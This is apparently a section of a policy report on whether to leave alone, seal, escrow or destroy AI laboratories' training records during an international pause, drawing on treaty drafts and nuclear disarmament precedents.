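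Newcomers would have a better chance of tracing such a fault than the Fogbank team did, if the old inputs survived. They could train one small model on the old data and another on the new, keeping everything else the same. If the results differed, they could swap half of the changed files at a time until they found the cause. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. That is less than an eightieth of the monitoring threshold in the MIRI draft, so a team could make hundreds of these comparisons during a pause.

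The method would fail if the effect appeared only in a large model, because the team would then have to run its comparisons at or near full size, and each one could take weeks. It would also fail if the laboratory had kept only the cleaned data and thrown away the original pages, since there would be nothing to compare. Storing those pages costs very little compared with a frontier run, but an engineer who thinks they are useless has no reason to keep them.

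## Proposals and precedents for sealing, escrowing or destroying records

Governments have sometimes sealed or destroyed weapon records on purpose, unlike the Fogbank process, which was lost by accident. The parties to a pause could do the same with records of AI training, which would leave less written expertise for both cheaters and people restarting lawfully. They could also try to preserve the records for a lawful restart while preventing anyone else from getting them. So far, people drafting agreements have written far more about processors than about records.

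### What the current proposals cover

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues deals mainly with new research. A technical body would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited and review the controlled kind. Members could not publish, teach or otherwise share prohibited research. Anyone who made a restricted discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel.

The articles on training, research and withdrawal contain no explicit rule for papers already public, or for the code, logs and internal documents that laboratories would hold on the agreement's first day. The research ban might still affect some of them. It covers "improvements" to training methods, which suggests new work, but it also bans teaching, and that would do little if it applied only to discoveries that nobody was allowed to make. It is therefore unclear whether a professor who explained a 2025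 paper on reinforcement learning would break the agreement.

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights developers have already released. They would limit further training of any existing model to 10^23 operations.

The draft would even add to the written record. Before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would have to show the technical body all its training code and data. Inspectors could read this material but not take it away. The body would also keep a whitelist of techniques. After ten years, the whitelist and the approved code would describe fairly well how to train a medium-sized model, and people would have used both recently.

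A member that withdrew would have to give up its large clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The only example given is chip-making equipment. If the phrase does not cover documents, a departing state would keep its written training methods.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither treaty requires members to hand over or destroy old design documents, so they offer little guidance on handling AI training records.

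US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would halt work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

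In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsors Sanders and Casar write that the new department would supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence" and the removal of dangerous capabilities from other systems. This refers to weights only indirectly. The summary contains nothing about publishing research or about existing papers, code and internal files, though a single page could easily omit provisions in the bill.

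| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Summary of the US bill |
|---|---|---|
| New research | Ban on publishing or teaching prohibited research | Not mentioned |
| Papers already public | No explicit rule in the articles on training, research or withdrawal | Not mentioned |
| Existing code and internal files | The same, though inspectors would see code and data for new monitored runs | Not mentioned |
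| Model weights | Existing models stay in use, with a limit on further training | Supervised destruction of superintelligence and removal of dangerous capabilities |

Destroying a superintelligence would achieve little if its developer kept the training code and data, because the developer could train it again. But the department would need records to remove a capability. It would also need people who knew how to retrain the model, and they would work much faster with the developer's files.

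The bill's higher threshold would also let American engineers keep practising on clusters of thousands of processors, which a limit of 10^24 operations would not. A run the size of Marin's largest, or even DeepSeek-V4, would fall just below or well below the bill's threshold of 10^25.

### Four options for existing records

The parties to an agreement could leave the records alone, as the current proposals mostly would. They could seal the records in place, so that each laboratory kept its archive but could not open it unnoticed. They could put the records in escrow with a third party that would release them only under agreed conditions. Or they could destroy the records.

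| | Leave alone | Seal in place | Escrow | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | None needed | The laboratory lists its files and inspectors check samples | The same, with a test that outsiders can read the files | A list made before destruction |
| Other copies | Stay where they are | The laboratory deletes them | The laboratory deletes them | The laboratory deletes them |
| Access for safety research | Whoever the laboratory admits | Supervised reading | Supervised reading, if the keyholders agree | None |
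| Release | Not needed | Inspectors remove the seal, or the host breaks it | Enough keyholders agree | Impossible |
| What inspectors can confirm | Nothing | The seal is intact | The deposit is intact and unopened | The listed copies are gone |

#### Making the inventory

Inspectors can check any file in a digital archive against an earlier inventory without seeing the other files. The laboratory's software computes a checksum for every file, combines the checksums in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one short code represents the whole archive. Inspectors keep that code. If they later want to check one file out of a million, the laboratory shows them the file and about 20 intermediate codes (because 2^20 is roughly a million), and they can confirm that nobody has altered it.

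This method proves that a listed file is unchanged, but it cannot reveal files that the laboratory left off the list. Inspectors would have to look for missing files in other ways, for example by asking former staff which experiments they remembered.

#### Sealing in place

Seals are routine in nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 23,000 of them at nuclear facilities, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote. A government can break a seal on its own territory at any time, so the seal can only warn other countries that it has been broken.

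A broken seal on plutonium gives useful warning, because the country that broke it still has to make a bomb. Seals on files are less useful as a warning, because someone could have copied the files before the inspectors arrived and could use the copy for decades without breaking the seal.

#### Escrow under several keys

To put an archive in escrow, a laboratory would encrypt it and use a technique called secret sharing to split the key among several parties, perhaps governments and an international body. In the simplest version, the key is a number, say 7, and software picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that height. If the line rises by 3 at each step, the parties receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two parties can combine their points to draw the line and find the key. One party alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single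 point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use curves instead of lines when more than two parties must agree.

The drafters would have to choose how many keyholders must agree. Suppose there are five, and that over the whole pause each independently has a 10% chance of letting its share leak and a 10% chance of losing it or refusing to use it. These numbers are invented.

| Shares needed | Chance that the archive leaks | Chance that nobody can open it |
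|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three shares looks like a sensible compromise, but governments would not act independently of one another. In a serious crisis, several might refuse at the same time, or allies might pool their shares.

Politics would probably raise the number of shares needed to open an escrow. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council that starts with the United States and China decides by consensus, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions. If an escrow followed the same rule, either country could block a lawful restart by withholding its share.

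An alternative is to release the archive automatically when the council finds that somebody has cheated, so that the others can catch up. That would discourage cheating, but it would also give a government that wanted the archive back a reason to accuse a rival.

The deposit also has to remain readable. Under START I, a 1991 treaty on nuclear missiles, each side shared the signals its missiles sent during test flights and had to supply the playback equipment and formatting information needed to understand them. An AI laboratory would similarly have to deposit its software and reference results, preferably after outsiders had tried to use them.

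Safety researchers would use the escrowed records most often. A researcher who wanted to know why a model had learned to deceive its testers, for example, would need to see its training data. Scher and colleagues suggest that lifting the ban should require a strong record of solving alignment problems, meaning problems in getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Making the records unreadable might therefore lengthen the pause. The drafters could apply their rules for inspectors to these researchers, who would read training data under supervision while software logged what they opened and prevented copying. Researchers could still remember some of what they read, including easily memorized details such as a learning-rate schedule.

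#### Destruction

A laboratory could wipe its disks while inspectors watched. If it had always encrypted its records, it could also delete the key, which would make every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. But any readable copies that employees had saved would survive.

### Libya's documents and the Swiss copies

Libya bought nuclear weapon designs from the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. In December 2003 it announced it would give up its weapons programmes. IAEA inspectors examined and sealed the design documents in Tripoli, and in January 2004 an aircraft carried them to the United States.

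The operation took little more than a month, under conditions that were close to ideal. Libya wanted to get rid of the documents, there were few enough to fly out, and the country receiving them already had better designs. None of these conditions would hold for a leading AI laboratory's files, and each government would expect its rival to learn something from them.

But Libya was only a customer of the network, which had other copies. Investigators later found weapon designs on computers belonging to members of a Swiss family who had worked with Khan. The Swiss government had the files destroyed in 2007, partly because it did not want to possess bomb designs. In 2009 it disclosed that copies had turned up in its prosecutors' archives.

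Switzerland had strong reasons to destroy those documents, yet it overlooked copies in its own offices. An inspector could easily miss copies in a company with thousands of employees, especially if the company was hiding them.

### South Africa's shredded records

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993. By then, staff had destroyed the weapon drawings and other technical documents, and an outside academic had checked their work.

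The IAEA had to establish that South Africa had declared all its nuclear material. The enrichment plant's operating records had survived, so inspectors could compare the uranium that went in with the product and waste that came out. Their first calculations did not balance, but after much more work on the records and the waste, they concluded that the remaining difference was within the margin of error.

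Inspectors had far less evidence about the weapons themselves. They could inspect buildings, read the surviving records of the dismantling and interview staff, but they could no longer check the staff's account against the original drawings. Nobody could rule out that an engineer had kept a copy at home. South Africa was unusually open with inspectors, which is one reason others came to believe it. A less trusted government that had shredded the same papers would probably have faced much more suspicion.

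The employees still had their knowledge after the documents were destroyed. In 1994, former employees in a dispute over severance pay threatened to reveal what they knew. AI engineers who lost their jobs in a pause could make the same threat, which would be more serious in the first few years than after several decades.

### Iran's hidden archive

In January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and removed about 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs. They concerned a nuclear weapons project that Iran had largely halted in 2003. Iran called the material a forgery, but Western governments and many independent experts considered it authentic.

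Iran had apparently kept the records for about 15 years after stopping the work, which suggests that somebody thought they might be useful again. The nuclear deal was in force at the time, with some of the most thorough inspections any country had ever accepted. The inspectors concentrated on uranium and equipment and did not find the archive.

An AI archive would be much easier to hide. At 40 characters a line, all of Megatron-LM comes to about 11 megabytes, the size of a few photographs. The 21.6 terabytes of training data in the K2-Horizon release would fit on one large hard drive. Chips and power stations are hard to conceal, so the drafters concentrate on them.

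But the hidden archive also harmed Iran. It named people and places, and information from it helped lead IAEA inspectors to undeclared sites, where in some cases they found particles of processed uranium. A cheater who kept a laboratory's logs would take a similar risk, because the logs would record which staff and processors were involved in each run. The cheater could reduce the risk by keeping only the code and settings, but would then lose much of the engineers' reasoning.

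### The attempt to restrict two flu papers

In 2011, research teams in the Netherlands and the United States changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the methods. Meanwhile, officials looked for a way to give the full papers to scientists and health authorities who needed them.

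Nobody found a workable way to share the full details of the two H5N1 bird flu papers only with approved scientists. It was unclear who should approve them, or how to stop hundreds of them from passing the details on. Research intended for open publication was exempt from export controls, but those controls might apply once the researchers agreed to restrict it. Reviewers, editors and colleagues had already seen the manuscripts. In March 2012 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity read revised versions and reversed its advice against publishing them in full, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

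The flu board reversed itself partly because of the practical problem of access, but also because it thought the revised papers showed less risk and more benefit. It had to devise an access scheme in a few months while two journals waited, which suggests that anyone proposing to seal AI methods should design one in advance.

For commercial reasons, AI companies already do what the board asked for. An agreement requiring them to continue would meet less resistance than one requiring universities to stop publishing.

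American law allows stronger measures than a request. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it, as well as a 1951 law that lets officials forbid an inventor to disclose an invention, and export rules that restricted cryptography until 1996. The courts have never settled whether the 1946 rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case as moot. Cryptography is a closer parallel to AI because it is software. Programmers spread strong encryption around the world years before the export rules changed.

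### Who still has copies

All these cases concerned documents that few people had seen, whereas most of the written expertise about AI training is already public. Thousands of people have downloaded the papers, open frameworks and fully open models, and no agreement could retrieve every copy. Existing models have also been trained on the public literature, so if a government removed a paper from every website, a person could still ask a downloaded model to explain the paper's method and would often get a good answer.

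An agreement could therefore affect only what laboratories have kept private. If the parties had perfectly sealed every internal file on 3 December 2026, they could at most have set everyone back to what was already public, which was roughly 16 to 25 months behind the closed laboratories.

A perfect seal is also unlikely. Suppose a laboratory's files exist in 200 places, counting backups, laptops and personal accounts, and inspectors have an independent 99% chance of clearing each one. The chance that they clear them all is only about 13%. The calculation is the same as in the weakest-link model, but here the low odds are a problem for the people trying to erase the knowledge. Google had strong reasons to watch for theft, yet its engineer Linwei Ding still copied its files.

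If some copies will survive, it matters who has them. If two countries could each resume frontier training within 12 months with their records and within 18 months without them, destroying both sets would give each country six more months' warning of the other's cheating. But if only one country destroyed its records, its rival would have a six-month lead. Neither can confirm what the other has done, so a cautious government would keep a copy and assume that the other had too. The countries that destroyed their records would mostly be those least likely to cheat.

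Escrow weakens this argument but doesn't remove it. A country that complied could hope to get its files back if its rival broke out of the pause, so it would have less reason to hide a copy. It would still have some reason, because it would have to wait for the keyholders to release the files.

The prospect of any of these measures could change what people write down. A laboratory that expected governments to destroy its records would have little reason to commission a manual, and its engineers might make private copies beforehand. A laboratory that expected a well-run escrow might instead spend the last months before a pause filling gaps in its documentation.

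### Records as evidence for inspectors

Destroying records can also make an agreement harder to verify. In the late 1990s, the US Energy Department admitted it could not find records proving that it had dismantled as many as 30,000 nuclear bombs between 1945 and 1975, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Bomb Records Are Lost, U.S. Says*.

The figure comes from subtracting the warheads the department could account for from the roughly 70,000 that outsiders estimated the country had built. About 11,000 were still in the stockpile, 1,741 were waiting for destruction, and the department had records of destroying 26,735 since 1975, which left roughly 30,500. Experts did not think anybody had hidden the missing bombs, and the department suggested it had not yet searched thoroughly. But Thomas Cochran, of the environmental group that had asked for the records, pointed out that if countries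 ever tried to eliminate nuclear weapons, each would want proof that the others had no secret stockpile.

Similarly, the department could not account for about 3% of the plutonium the country had made since the Second World War (2.8 of 95.5 tons).

Researchers call the methods for reconstructing such histories nuclear archaeology. Some use physical traces, such as changes in the graphite of an old reactor, which show how much plutonium it could have made. Others use documents. An investigator compares a reactor's operating logs with its fuel deliveries, power output and waste, because a government hiding some production would have to falsify all of them consistently. The IAEA's work on South Africa's enrichment plant was an early example.

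Inspectors of an AI pause would want to do something similar, to find out whether a laboratory had trained a model it had not declared. They could compare the capacity of its processors with the runs in its logs. An H100, NVIDIA's standard processor for training in the mid-2020s, performs up to 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. A site with 100,000 of them, working at 40% of top speed for a year, would perform about

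100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 1.2 × 10^27

operations. If the logs left 3% of that unexplained, as with the plutonium, the gap would be about 3.7 × 10^25 operations. That is enough for a run 37 times the size of the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues.

A gap like that would usually have an innocent cause, such as crashed jobs or processors serving customers. Old logs are the best way to check, because a processor keeps almost no trace of last year's work, unlike a reactor's graphite, which retains evidence of how the reactor was run. If the laboratory had destroyed its logs, inspectors would have little beyond electricity bills and interviews.

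The parties could keep the evidence and still restrict at least some of the expertise. Inspectors mostly need to know when each run took place, how many processors it used and what model it produced. They do not need the data mixture or the engineers' reasons for going back to a checkpoint, so a laboratory could give them the first kind of record and put the second in escrow, with checksums to show that both came from the same log. The separation would be imperfect, because a competitor could learn something about how the laboratory planned its experiments even from a list of run sizes.

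### The case for letting knowledge erode

Writers on irreversible disarmament think losing knowledge helps an agreement last. Ritchie describes a scale of how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. At one end, a state takes its bombs apart but keeps the components and factories. At the other, it gives up every means of production. He would extend the scale to cover civilian reactors.

Ritchie accepts that a state determined to rebuild its weapons, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so from any point on the scale. He therefore distinguishes total irreversibility, which nobody can achieve, from adequate irreversibility, which makes rearming hard enough for the purpose. On this view, the survival of some copies is not a reason to reject sealing records. A measure might be worth having even if it added only six months to a cheater's breakout time.

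Ritchie also thinks a weapons complex needs constant maintenance. Somebody has to fund the programmes, write the manuals and train recruits, and if they stop, the system starts to deteriorate. For AI, this suggests that the parties could get some of the benefit of destroying records without actually destroying them. If nobody paid to maintain the frameworks, migrate the archives or teach from the logs, the records would become harder to use every year. The parties could do this without inspectors, although a government could secretly pay for the upkeep.

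Others want the ability to rebuild to survive, and worry that it would not. Some strategists have proposed that countries without nuclear weapons could still deter one another, because each would know that the others could rearm. In a 2010 paper quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute doubted that this would work, because experts had told him that a workforce with no experience of building or testing American weapons might barely be able to reproduce the existing designs quickly and reliably. The commentary that quotes him presents the same point as hopeful, since disarmed states might stay disarmed for longer, which is much the same reasoning as the uninvention thesis.

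Both readings apply to a pause. If the United States and China each refrained from cheating partly because the other could catch up quickly, losing expertise would weaken that restraint, particularly if one country lost it faster. But they would welcome the loss if they were more worried about a sudden breakout by anyone.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because people who want to abolish those weapons do not plan to build them again, whereas most people drafting AI agreements expect frontier training to resume. After a five-year pause, most of the engineers would still remember a good deal of what the destroyed records had contained. Over several decades, the engineers would forget or die, so destroying the records would eliminate much more knowledge, but it would also leave less for the people who eventually had to restart training safely.
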